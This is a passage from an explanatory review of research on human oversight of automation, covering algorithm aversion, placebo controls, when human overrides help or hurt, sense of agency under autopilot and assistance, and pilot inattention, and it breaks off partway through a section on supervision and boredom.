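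A person could also avoid algorithms because she dislikes them, whether or not they leave her any control. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, separates this distaste from beliefs about ability. In her model, a person judging two identical pieces of work, one from a human and one from an algorithm, rates them differently by:

gap = w × (believed human ability − believed algorithm ability) + (distaste for algorithms − distaste for humans)

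The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and is smaller the more clearly she can see the quality of the work. Suppose she believes economists deserve 70 points on average and chatbots 60, and her distaste for chatbots lowers her rating of them by another 3. If the work is hard to judge and w is 0.5, half of the 10-point difference counts, and the total gap is 5 + 3 = 8 points. If she can check the answer completely, w is 0 and only the 3 points of distaste remain. Any aversion that remains when the evidence is clear is therefore distaste, and the rest comes from her beliefs about ability.

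Antoniou asked 349 people in the UK to judge whether five answers to economic questions were correct, and paid them 50 pence for each right judgement. Some people got questions with a mathematical answer, and others got questions about policy. She told some that the answers came from economists, some that they came from AI chatbots, and others nothing about the source. The answers were the same whatever she told them. She subtracted the number of answers each person rejected from the number they accepted, giving a score from −5 to 5. Scores were 0.26 higher for economists than for chatbots on the policy questions and 0.12 lower on the mathematical ones, but neither difference was statistically significant.

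This is weak evidence against aversion. Antoniou calculated that the experiment had only about a 52% chance of detecting an effect of the size she observed on the policy questions. The questions also may not have worked as intended, because participants judged about 1.2 more answers correctly on the policy questions, which were supposed to be harder to judge.

The experiment also provides little evidence about control, because participants made every judgement themselves and could reject any answer the algorithm gave. Antoniou notes that aversion may matter more when people delegate decisions and can regret the outcome. Her model is still useful for that case. An override gives people who doubt the algorithm's ability a way to act on that doubt, but it won't change what people dislike if they refuse to delegate out of distaste for algorithms.

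### Controls that satisfy without working

If people value having a say for its own sake, a control that does nothing might still please them. The best-known evidence comes from experiments on the "illusion of control" that the psychologist Ellen Langer published in 1975. In one, office workers bought $1 lottery tickets. Some picked their own ticket and others were handed one. When Langer later asked what they would sell it for, those who had picked wanted $8.67 on average and the others $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning.

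Langer took the higher prices people asked for tickets they had chosen to mean that choosing made them feel more likely to win. But a selling price doesn't show what the seller believes about the odds. Someone may ask more for a ticket because she likes the one she picked, or because she would regret selling a winner she had chosen. Owens and colleagues similarly distinguish an illusion of control, which is a mistaken belief, from a control premium, which is a preference.

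*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports 17 experiments, with 10,825 people, that tested the belief. Choosing between equivalent options rarely made people feel more likely to get a good outcome. When it seemed to, this was because some participants already believed that the options differed, for instance that one number was luckier than another. A useless choice doesn't usually seem to fool people about their chances, though they may still enjoy it, so the premiums above are less likely to be just mistakes about the odds.

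One way to test whether people want control for its own sake is to give them controls that don't work. In *The illusion of control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) built a social media feed with settings that were supposed to change which posts came first. The settings worked for some users and changed the feed at random for others. Users were more satisfied with the feed when it had settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed didn't match what they had asked for, they often blamed themselves.

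*Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) later found a much smaller effect. Vaccaro, a member of the original team, also worked on this study, so its correction deserves more weight than the 2018 figure. The researchers consider the weak effect another argument against placebo controls, which were already objectionable because they deceive people. Fake settings would probably do little to satisfy a company's users.

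Users also find it hard to tell from a feed whether a setting works, since nobody knows what the feed would have contained without it. They can more easily notice that a control has failed when they have asked for something specific. In 2022 the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, tested the buttons YouTube users press to reject recommendations. More than 22,000 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting a video. Depending on the volunteer's group, the extension either sent the rejection to YouTube through one of YouTube's own controls or didn't send it. Mozilla then compared how often YouTube kept recommending similar videos.

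"Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of the unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history 29%, the "dislike" button 12%, and "not interested" 11%. These controls had real but weak effects, yet they didn't satisfy people the way the fake feed settings had. Many of the users Mozilla surveyed said the controls had made no difference. YouTube replied that it deliberately doesn't let the buttons block whole topics or viewpoints, because blocking them could create echo chambers.

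Later evidence is more favourable to YouTube. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2024), Liu, Wu and Resnick used automated accounts that watched many videos on one topic and then tried to remove that topic from their recommendations. Repeatedly pressing "not interested" removed 88% of the topic's videos from the home page on average, but no method had much effect on the recommendations beside a video. The accounts were more persistent than most people would be, which may explain part of the difference from Mozilla's result. In their survey of 300 American users, 44% didn't know the button existed, so they had effective control without perceiving it, the reverse of a placebo.

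### People who would rather hand over

Many people don't want to make decisions. Even in the experiment by Owens and colleagues, some students accepted lower expected pay to have it depend on a partner. Psychologists have treated the desire for control as a stable personality trait since Burger and Cooper described it in 1979. People low in this trait dislike responsibility, even for their own lives, and prefer that others decide for them.

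A person may reasonably judge that the result of making a decision isn't worth the effort. Many participants in the investment experiments preferred the option with less control when it promised a higher return. Schaap and colleagues therefore expect people to adopt automated decisions quite easily in many areas of life, which they consider a reason for public debate.

Concern about blame can lead people to keep control or to give it up. Owens and colleagues mention several studies in which people delegated a harmful decision to shift the blame for it. In one, by Bartling and Fischbacher, a participant could divide money unfairly herself or let somebody else decide. If she delegated and the other person chose the unfair division, those who lost out punished mainly that person. A manager who lets a program choose whom to lay off may also hope to shift the blame.

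It isn't clear that using a machine can protect a manager from blame, because people may hold the manager responsible for using it. Gogoll and Uhl, whom Antoniou cites, found people hesitant to delegate moral decisions to a machine. Avoiding blame has the least direct evidence of the three motives in research on algorithms. Neither Schaap and colleagues nor Antoniou varied who would be held responsible for a bad result.

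Many people seem to want both automation and some control. In Penn State's *Convenience, control among benefits that inspire automated feature use*, a report on research by Chen, Lee and Sundar, S. Shyam Sundar says that people are happy to hand tedious tasks to a machine but want to keep the right to step in, and to be notified so that they can consent. Sundar, who studies media effects at Penn State, calls this mixture of automation and interaction "interpassivity". He thinks autocorrect often fails to provide this, because the phone puts in its own version and the user has to take extra steps to restore what she typed.

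Chen and colleagues held focus groups with 18 people and then surveyed 498 about 11 automated features, including autosave, autocorrect and autoplay. Participants found some features more convenient than others but rated user control as equally important for all of them. If they wanted control only to correct errors, they would probably have rated it as more important for autocorrect, which regularly gets words wrong, than for autosave. The equal ratings may therefore reflect a more general wish to have a say. However, respondents could call control important without giving up any convenience for it.

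Notifying people afterward (step 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale) and asking for their consent beforehand (step 5) also make very different demands on them. Most people would find it annoying to approve every autosave, but a message that a payment has already gone out may come too late. Sundar's account doesn't settle which tasks need consent beforehand. That probably depends on how much harm a mistake could do and how easily the user could reverse it.

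## When overriding automation improves results and when it worsens them

People like being able to override a system, but their overrides can make its results worse. An override helps only if the person's answer is better than the system's in that case. Someone who catches most of a system's mistakes may still do more harm than good if she also changes many correct answers.

### The break-even point

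Suppose a clerk checks the work of a program that reads invoices. The program fails with probability p. The clerk catches a share h of the failures, and each catch avoids a loss L. She also wrongly overrides a share f of the correct outputs, and each of these mistakes costs C. Her average net gain per invoice is:

net gain = p × h × L − (1 − p) × f × C

If the program gets 5% of invoices wrong and both kinds of mistake do equal harm, her overrides improve results only when 0.05 × h is larger than 0.95 × f. So h, the share of wrong invoices she fixes, must be more than 19 times f, the share of correct invoices she spoils. Out of 1,000 invoices, 50 are wrong and 950 are right. If she fixes 60% of the wrong ones, she repairs 30 invoices, so she must spoil fewer than 30 of the 950 correct ones, or about 3%.

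The table shows how this limit moves when she still catches 60% of failures.

| Share of outputs that fail | Loss from a missed failure, compared with the cost of a wrong override | Share of correct outputs she can wrongly override before she does net harm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | The same | 15% |
| 5% | The same | 3.2% |
| 1% | The same | 0.6% |
| 5% | Ten times as large | 32% |

As a system improves, the person checking it has to override it more selectively, because there are fewer failures to catch and more correct outputs to spoil. But frequent overrides can still be justified when missing a failure does much more harm than overriding a correct output. For example, if a missed failure means paying a fraudster and a wrong override only delays an honest payment by an hour, a clerk checking a payment program can reasonably make many wrong overrides even when the program rarely fails.

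The formula leaves out the cost of the clerk's time. It also counts a failure as caught only if she notices it and corrects it properly, so inattention and wrong corrections both lower h.

### What a cap on adjustments can do

When the output is a number, a designer can limit the harm by limiting how far people may move it. Let m be the model's forecast, y the true value, a the person's adjustment and b the largest adjustment allowed. Then:

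|m + a − y| ≤ |m − y| + |a| ≤ |m − y| + b

Moving a forecast by b adds at most b to its error, which happens when the move is away from the true value. The same limit applies to the average error. The model in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, so if people could move each forecast by at most 2 percentiles, even the worst possible adjustments would leave an average error of 19.5.

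The cap limits the benefit of overriding as much as the harm, so allowing such small overrides is useful mainly because it makes people more willing to use the model at all.

In the bicycle-rental experiment in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, average errors were 128.3 bikes in the group that could not change the model's predictions, 109.5 in the group that could change them by up to 50, and 100.0 in the group that could use them freely. The last group did worse than the model alone, which was off by about 80, but much better than the first group, because nearly half of the first group had rejected the model and forecast by themselves. Only one of the people who forecast without seeing the model's predictions beat the model, compared with 67 of those who saw them.

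Letting people adjust a model's output reduces accuracy if they would otherwise have followed the model exactly, but improves it if they would otherwise have ignored the model.

The bound also applies only to the average size of the error. If a course admits only students who reach the 50th percentile, moving a student from 51 to 49 rules that student out. Yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant bail, can't be adjusted by a small amount.

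### Missing the largest errors

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) gave the maths-score task to 292 people in Switzerland. Participants chose between a model's estimates and another person's. The researchers had selected estimates that were almost identical and told participants that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. One group had to accept the estimates, and the other could change them by any amount.

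People chose the algorithm 66% of the time when they had to accept its estimates, and being able to adjust the estimates raised this by 7 percentage points. But the adjustments increased the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. People who could adjust the estimates were still more confident in their predictions, with an average rating of 48 out of 100, against 41 for those who could not.

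Participants also intervened slightly less when the recommendations were least accurate. In Sele and Chugunova's study, the least accurate quarter of recommendations were off by 26 percentiles or more. Participants adjusted 60% of these and 64% of the others. When they made a change, they moved the least accurate recommendations by 9.6 percentiles on average and the others by 11.3.

Sele and Chugunova conclude that the human monitors failed as an "emergency brake", but the experiment gave them little chance to act as one. They saw the same nine facts about each student that the model used, and nobody told them how accurate their earlier predictions had been. A very large error in this task probably means that a student did much better or worse than her profile suggested, and nothing on the screen would have revealed that. A loan officer is better placed to catch such errors if he can phone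 the applicant and learn something the model doesn't take into account.

The loss of 0.6 percentiles is also small. The extra uptake did not improve accuracy here, because the human source was as accurate as the algorithm. If people would otherwise have relied on their own, worse forecasts, the extra uptake could easily have made up for the loss.

### Judging before or after the system

Some institutions ask the person to judge a case before she sees the system's answer, so that the answer can't influence her. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 150 people from Spain. Participants read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI system also gave a rating, which in the third case contradicted the statements. Half of the participants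 confirmed or modified the AI's rating before giving their own judgement, and the other half gave their own judgement first.

In the case where the AI was wrong, 66.2% of those who judged first gave the right answer, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the AI's rating before judging. But once the people who had judged first saw the wrong rating and had to confirm or modify it, only 43.2% settled on the right answer. This was not significantly better than the 34.2% in the other group at the same step.

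Of the 150 participants, only 25 accepted the system's wrong rating. Another 58 replaced it with the right one, and the remaining 67 chose "medium", which was also wrong. These 67 noticed the failure but did not correct it, so they do not count as having caught it in the break-even formula.

A second experiment, with 260 people, nine cases and clearer evidence, gave a similar result. Judging first again made people's own judgements more accurate when the AI was wrong. But when people confirmed or modified the AI's rating, about 30% of each group were right in all three cases where the AI was wrong.

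People who judge first may also miss some good advice. In the first experiment, people were more accurate on the two cases where the AI was right if they saw its rating before judging, but the second experiment found no such significant difference.

Agudo and colleagues suggest letting the person decide and using the AI only for a second opinion, with a third party to settle disagreements. They didn't test this arrangement, but their results suggest that an organisation should keep a record of the person's first judgement, since people may abandon a correct one when a machine disagrees.

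Participants in an experiment imitating RisCanvi, a program used in Catalonia to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend, rejected the system's answer much more readily than officials there do. The officials reportedly disagree with RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time. This figure alone can't show whether they override it too rarely, because that depends on how often they could have judged more accurately than the program.

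### When the person is better at the task

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers a much wider range of tasks. (This is Michelle Vaccaro, not the Vaccaro who studied fake feed settings.) The meta-analysis combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so nearly all of this evidence concerns people who could override the AI.

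They expressed each result as Hedges' g, which measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores vary. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23.

When people outperformed the AI, combining the two beat either alone by 0.46, but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

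Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single study. In both tasks the AI was right 73% of the time:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Because the AI failed equally often in both tasks, people broke even in either one if they caught its errors at about 2.7 times the rate at which they spoiled its correct answers (0.73 ÷ 0.27). In the bird task, they scored 17 percentage points higher than the AI, so they must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 errors. In the review task, they scored 4 points lower, so they must have spoiled at least 4 of every 73 correct answers, plus one more for each error they corrected.

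Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves. That would explain the bird result, where people working with AI did better than either people or the AI alone. If they had chosen at random between their own answer and the AI's, they would have scored somewhere between the two.

The better of the two is a demanding benchmark, because an organisation may not know in advance which one that is. Chance also slightly inflates this benchmark, since the higher of two measured scores is more likely to have benefited from luck. These points make the average loss of 0.23 less discouraging, but they can hardly explain the wide gap between 0.46 and −0.54.

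Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. They used AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. The new analysis covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier one. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (by 0.35).

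The second figure is based on only 171 results, because few experiments measured how well the AI did by itself. The pipeline may also have introduced errors, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, a similar pattern in a nearly separate set of studies suggests that more capable AI hasn't made it more valuable, on average, to give people the final say.

Results were better when the person and the AI each handled different parts of the work. This is only a correlation, and experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways. The result would make sense if people do better at a part of the job that suits them than at checking a machine that is better than they are at the whole job.

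### What a person can add

Participants in most of these experiments saw the same information as the system. At work, people often know something that is missing from the system's data, which is the usual argument for letting them override it. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020) tested this argument at a car parts retailer, whose merchants could override a data-driven tool.

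The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but raised it for products whose sales were still growing. They lowered it for products whose sales had levelled off or were declining. A likely reason is that a new part has a short sales history, so a merchant who knows the trade can add a lot of information that the records lack. After several years of steady sales, the records probably contain most of what the merchant knows. The retailer might have done better by allowing overrides only for newer products.

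Overriding a system's advice can improve results. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* examined 19,417 combinations of item and store in a supermarket chain and found that managers consistently changed the automated order advice. The system was designed to minimise cost, and the managers may have had different incentives. For example, a manager might order early so that her staff don't have to fill shelves on the busiest day. If the system doesn't account for the cost of that work, her override can be good for the shop even if it looks wasteful in the inventory figures.

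Other patterns are harder to explain by special knowledge. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) reports that store managers kept postponing orders the system recommended and rushed to place orders it didn't. People who are allowed to use their local knowledge also don't always use it. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* reports that when a pharmacy chain let its managers set prices, they didn't start doing so for two months.

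A system's advice can improve managers' decisions even when they know things that its data lack. *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores* (Li, Wang and Xu, 2025) compared shops that received a recommendation system with shops that didn't. The system improved service levels by 2.9% without extra stock and cut the time managers spent on ordering. The comparison doesn't show whether the managers would have done better still by following the advice exactly.

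An override can also add information when the person can see the failure by checking the answer against something independent of the system. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared how 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and 702 young, university-educated members of the public identified aircraft as friendly or enemy. After giving a first answer, participants usually received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change it.

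In the easier rounds, participants could check the advice against the shape of the wings and tail. Even so, the public followed wrong AI advice in an estimated 18.2% of cases and the cadets in 8.3%. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the source of the advice had been extensively tested as when they read that it was still being tested. This information made almost no difference to the public.

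Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the contrast, but the two surveys took place three years apart and the cadets knew more about AI.

They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would be a very high rate of wrong overrides. The figure is probably inflated. It is based on roughly as many trials as there were easier rounds with AI advice in total, so it seems to include trials where people's first answer already agreed with the advice and they had nothing to change.

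People also need feedback on their decisions to get better at overriding, but ordinary experience can mislead them. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* describes staff who ordered less than the system proposed after a product had sold out, which made results worse. The paper's explanation is "censorship bias". If a shop stocks 20 loaves and sells them all by noon, the till records 20 sales, even if 35 customers wanted bread. Staff who treat 20 as the demand will see no reason to order more, and may run out again.

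People who override a system often can't see whether the override helped. A clerk who blocks a payment as fraudulent may never learn that it was legitimate, and a manager who cuts an order doesn't see the sales she lost. Forecast overrides are easier to check because the actual figure usually becomes known whichever forecast the firm used. If the firm has kept both the system's forecasts and an employee's revisions, it can show her which revisions helped.

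## How automation weakens the feeling of being in control

When a person lets an automated system carry on, her part in the result is less clear than when she overrides it, and she may stop feeling that the result is hers. Sense of agency is the feeling of causing events through one's own actions. This feeling is private and comes in degrees, so much of what we know about how automation affects it depends on how researchers measure it.

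### Ratings and time estimates

The simplest way to measure the feeling of control is to ask participants after a task to rate how much control they felt they had, for instance from 1 to 7. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019) warn in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* that people who notice that a task has several versions tend to rate them differently, even if they felt equally in control of all of them.

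The other common method relies on an effect called intentional binding. People who press a key and then hear a tone tend to judge the two events as closer together in time than they were. Many researchers take this as a sign that people feel they caused the tone, and so treat a shorter estimate of the interval as evidence of a stronger sense of agency.

In the original procedure, participants watch a clock hand that goes round every 2.56 seconds and report where it was when an event happened. In an invented example, a participant correctly times a keypress that has no effect and a tone she didn't cause. When her keypress causes a tone 250 milliseconds later, she places the keypress 15 milliseconds too late and the tone 45 milliseconds too early. The gap seems to last 190 milliseconds instead of 250, so the binding is 60 milliseconds.

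In many later experiments, participants estimate how long the gap between the action and its effect was. This is easier for them, but it can't show whether the action or the effect seemed to shift in time. Estimates from both procedures are noisy, so researchers have to average over many trials.

### Four levels of autopilot

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used both ratings and time estimates in a simulated flying task. Their 13 participants came from the French aerospace lab but had no particular expertise in flying. With the least automation, a trial went like this:

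1. The aircraft followed its planned route until another aircraft appeared in its way. The system marked the obstacle with a red circle.
2. The participant decided on a new heading.
3. She set the heading with a scroll wheel.
4. She pressed a button to engage it, and a green light and a short sound confirmed this.
5. After 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds, a message told her whether she had resolved the conflict.
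6. She estimated the time between her button press and the message, on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds.

The system took over one more of these steps at each higher level:

| Level | Who chooses the heading | Who sets it | Who engages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Person | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision | System | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision and setting | System | System | Person |
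| Full automation | System | System | System |

Participants completed nine trials at each level, then rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. Their time estimates grew longer and their ratings fell with each increase in automation. The level of automation accounted for 69% of the variation in the time estimates and 79% in the ratings, after excluding variation due to the delays and to stable differences between people.

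The first three levels all ended with the same button press, but participants judged the interval after the press as longer when the system had done more of the work before it. At the third level, they only had to approve a manoeuvre the system had already prepared, which is close to step 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. They could still withhold approval, but they felt less like the cause of the manoeuvre than when they had set the heading themselves.

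The step to full automation is harder to interpret. Participants no longer pressed anything, so they timed the interval from the green light instead of from their own action, which may explain some of the difference.

The sample was also small, and automation did not reliably change time estimates at the shortest delay. Berberian and colleagues report a strong correlation between the two measures within each participant, averaging −0.84. But each correlation uses only four data points, and both measures changed steadily as automation increased, which could produce a strong correlation even if they measured different things.

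### Help that strengthens the feeling

In the earlier experiment, by contrast, a program ignored people's wrong commands, and this help made them feel more in control. In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021) looked for the point at which help stops having this effect.

In two experiments with 30 people each, participants used a joystick to keep a cursor at the centre of a bar that moved unpredictably across the screen. The computer shrank their errors by a fixed share, a:

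displayed error = (1 − a) × actual error

A participant's 100-pixel error appeared on screen as 67 pixels with 33% automation and 10 pixels with 90%. With full automation, the cursor stayed in the centre whatever she did with the joystick. In some trials, the computer enlarged her errors instead. The researchers didn't tell participants about any of this. After each trial of about 17 seconds, participants rated their control and their performance from 1 to 7.

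| Change the computer made to the error | Rating of control, compared with no automation |
|---|---|
| Enlarged by 66% | Lower |
| Enlarged by 33% | No significant difference |
| Reduced by 33% | Higher |
| Reduced by 66%, 80%, 85% or 90% | No significant difference |
| Reduced by 95%, or removed entirely | Lower |

Participants rated their performance higher with computer help than without it, even under full automation. They could see that the tracking was excellent but no longer felt that they were doing it.

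Ueda and colleagues explain this with the comparator model, in which people predict what their movements will do and compare the prediction with what happens. Someone whose aim is slightly off may not notice a small correction, and because the cursor is where she wanted it, she feels that she put it there. With 95% automation, she can push the joystick well off target and the cursor hardly leaves the centre, which doesn't match her prediction. Failing to notice the help can't be the whole explanation, though, because Ueda and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Inoue, Takeda and Kimura in which assistance raised agency even when participants knew about it.

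More automation therefore doesn't always mean less agency. The autopilot took away the choice of heading and then the work of setting it, while the joystick help improved the results of movements people still made towards their own goal. A car that corrects a driver's small steering errors resembles the joystick help, but one that decides when to overtake is more like the autopilot.

The 90% figure describes how far a computer shrank errors in one simple task, so it shouldn't become a design target. It doesn't mean that a system can do 90% of a job without weakening agency. The lack of a significant difference between 66% and 90% also doesn't prove that people felt as much in control as without help, since 30 people are too few to rule out a small loss. Ueda and colleagues expect the limit to vary, and suggest it might be higher on a tanker, which responds so slowly that its crew can't easily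 tell what their own steering has done.

### Raising agency without giving back control

If people's sense of agency depends partly on what they see after acting, a designer might increase it without changing who controls the outcome. In *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, Nakashima and Kumada (2022) had participants press a key to brake a moving circle near a goal. They warned participants that the circle would often stop regardless of the keypress, and in 86% of trials it did. In half of these automatic trials, the circle flashed white when the participant pressed the key.

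The flash raised the average rating of agency over the stop from 5.82 to 6.08 on a scale from 0 to 10, even though it had nothing to do with stopping. In a second experiment with new participants, the rating rose from 5.07 to 5.51. In trials where the keypress stopped the circle, ratings were 6.80 in the first experiment and 6.47 in the second, so the flash closed between a quarter and a third of the gap between automatic and manual control.

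Flashes at random moments lowered the ratings, which suggests the flash didn't work merely by drawing attention. A white square that appeared above the circle after a keypress had no significant effect, and neither did the flash when participants knew they were always in control.

Nakashima and Kumada also found that people whose ratings fell most under automation gained most from the flash. This finding is of limited value because they calculated both the fall and the gain from the same ratings of automatic trials without a flash, so anyone who happened to rate those trials unusually low would score high on both.

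This method, like placebo settings in a feed, gives people a feeling of control without actual control. Nakashima and Kumada warn that it could deceive users and make them careless. They add that it wouldn't help someone who only watches a system, because that person takes no action for the system to respond to.

A more honest approach is to tell people what the system is about to do. Le Goff, Rey and colleagues tested this in two experiments in *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*. According to *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability* (Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian, 2023), announcing the system's intentions improved agency, performance and acceptance. An operator who knows the aircraft is about to turn left can at least check the turn against her own plan.

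Vantrepotte and colleagues tested the effect of displaying a system's confidence. Participants pressed an arrow key to avoid a cloud of drifting dots. Sometimes they chose the direction themselves, and sometimes they had to follow the system's choice. They then estimated the delay before a tone. People found the system somewhat more useful when it displayed its confidence, but the display had no significant overall effect on binding. It seems to have strengthened binding mainly when the system was unreliable.

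### Video feeds and cars

On a video feed, the user's actions and their effects are harder to separate. In *Am I in Control?*, Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026) changed two features of TikTok for 20 people aged 21 to 28, who used their own accounts on a tablet. One change replaced autoplay with a click to start each video, and the other replaced infinite scroll with a "load more" button after a fixed number of videos. Participants used each version for 4 to 12 minutes, estimated how long they had spent, and answered an 11-item questionnaire about agency.

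| Version of the feed | Average agency score | Average overestimate of time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard TikTok | 4.56 | 271 seconds |
| "Load more" button | 4.75 | 277 seconds |
| Click to play | 5.25 | 200 seconds |
| Both changes | 5.20 | 187 seconds |

Agency scores rose significantly in the two versions with click-to-play, but not in the version with only the "load more" button. People felt more in control even though the recommendation system still chose which videos to offer them. Monge Roffarello and De Luca caution that the extra effort may explain the difference, since click-to-play interrupted people far more often than the button did.

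The time estimates are weaker evidence because they varied so much between people that the apparent improvement could be chance. They also measure awareness of a whole session, not binding between an action and its effect.

Participants preferred the "load more" button to click-to-play, although it gave them less of a sense of agency. One said they opened TikTok "to let myself be carried along". A feed can reasonably offer that, but pilots and drivers using automation may have to take over at any moment.

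Wen and colleagues think a driver's sense of agency depends mainly on whether the car does what she intends, because she can't predict its exact movements when she shares control with it. They describe a study in which reminders kept drivers' hands on the wheel and eyes on the road, but the drivers still failed to prevent a crash into an obstacle. They conclude that engagement has to be mental as well as physical. The drivers hadn't necessarily lost their sense of agency, though, since they may have expected the car to brake.

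Measuring agency in a moving car is also difficult because people can't stop every few seconds to rate their control or estimate a time interval. Some researchers instead look for signs of agency in recordings of brain activity. One brain rhythm weakens when people feel in control of a continuous movement, but it also weakens when they pay attention or prepare to move.

### What binding measures

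Binding is useful only if it reflects agency, and psychologists disagree about whether it does. *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future* (2012) reports that people also judge the interval between a cause and its effect as shorter when the cause is mechanical. On this view, binding shows that people see one event as causing another, whether or not the cause was their own action.

In *No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding*, Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024) compared voluntary movements, passive movements and external events that were about equally predictable. People's time estimates were no shorter after voluntary movements than after passive ones, but were shorter after either kind of movement than after an external event. Kong and colleagues attribute this shortening, called binding, to prediction and to the way people combine information from their senses.

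Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, reached the opposite conclusion. They repeated a virtual-reality experiment by Suzuki and colleagues, who had found equal binding whether people pressed a button or watched a virtual hand press it. In Wiesing and Zimmermann's first experiment, 26 people did both, and their estimates averaged 271 milliseconds when they pressed the button and 335 when they watched the hand. Two further attempts, including one that copied the original method, also failed to reproduce Suzuki and colleagues' result.

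Even if intention contributes to binding, binding does not always match how much control people feel they have. *Intentional binding decreases during learning* (2025) reports that binding weakens as people learn a task, although people usually rate their agency higher when they perform better.

The results of Vantrepotte and colleagues are also hard to reconcile with the usual interpretation. When the system didn't display its confidence, binding was stronger if the system chose the direction (156 milliseconds) than if the participant did (121). Binding was also strongest with the least reliable system, which people found least useful. Vantrepotte and colleagues suggest that binding reflects people's mental effort, which would rise when they can't count on the system. They collected no ratings of agency, so we can't check whether participants felt more in control when they tried harder.

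This dispute only partly undermines the autopilot experiment, because its ratings support the same conclusion as its time estimates. But the ratings have the weakness that Wen and colleagues describe, and participants could see how much the system had taken over. Some may have reported how much they had done, which may differ from how much control they felt.

### Does a weaker sense of agency make people worse supervisors?

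Pagliari and colleagues call the sense of agency a "potential mediator" between automation and the trouble people have in taking over, meaning that automation may weaken the sense of agency and so make people worse at noticing and correcting failures. They cite findings that people pay more attention to events they control and remember them better, and that brain responses involved in monitoring the results of actions are weaker when agency is reduced.

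These findings make the idea plausible, but they mostly show that people's sense of agency and their monitoring change together. Taking away people's control also takes away their reasons to pay attention, their practice and some of the information they get by acting. Pagliari and colleagues mention a study in which drivers braked more slowly in an emergency when they were using cruise control. The drivers may have felt less in control of the car, but their feet may also have been further from the brake.

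The causation could also be reversed, with attention strengthening the sense of agency. This would follow if Vantrepotte and colleagues are right that an unreliable system makes people try harder and that this effort increases binding.

An experiment could separate these explanations by changing how much control people feel without changing their actual control, then making the system fail. Nakashima and Kumada's flash changes the feeling in this way, but they measured only ratings. If people who saw the flash noticed failures sooner, that would support a causal role for agency. They might instead notice failures later, because they believed their keypress was stopping the circle.

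## How supervising automation leads to boredom and inattention

The usual explanation for why people miss failures in an automated system they supervise is that having less to do leaves them understimulated, so their minds wander or they turn to another task, and they check the system less. The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others.

Boredom and inattention can occur separately. *Fast-Forward to Boredom* (Tam and Inzlicht, 2024) uses a standard definition of boredom as an "aversive state of wanting, but being unable, to engage in satisfying activity". By this definition, a night guard who contentedly daydreams in front of her screens is inattentive but not bored, while a bored guard may still notice everything because she forces herself to look. A study that finds boredom has therefore not necessarily found inattention, and most of the studies below measured only one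 of the two.

### When people have less to do

Automation frees pilots from routine control work, and airlines hope they will use the time to think ahead. Casner and Schooler (2014), in *Thoughts in Flight*, tested whether they do. Eighteen airline pilots flew an approach to New York's JFK airport in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The aircraft steered itself along the route, and the pilots chose how to manage the descent. With more automation, the flight computer decided when to descend and how to meet the required altitudes and speed. With less, the pilots made these decisions and entered each altitude and speed themselves.

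Every two minutes, a researcher asked the pilot what they were thinking about. The answer could be the task at hand, something else about the flight (such as a later stage), or something unrelated (such as dinner). The pilots gave 144 answers in all.

| Situation when the researcher asked | Answers | Task at hand | Other thoughts about the flight | Unrelated thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less automation | 24 | 50% | 29% | 21% |
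| More automation | 120 | 27% | 56% | 18% |
| Missing a required altitude or speed | 28 | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| Meeting the requirements | 116 | 26% | 53% | 21% |
| Operating the automation's controls | 43 | 47% | 51% | 2% |
| Not operating them | 101 | 24% | 52% | 25% |

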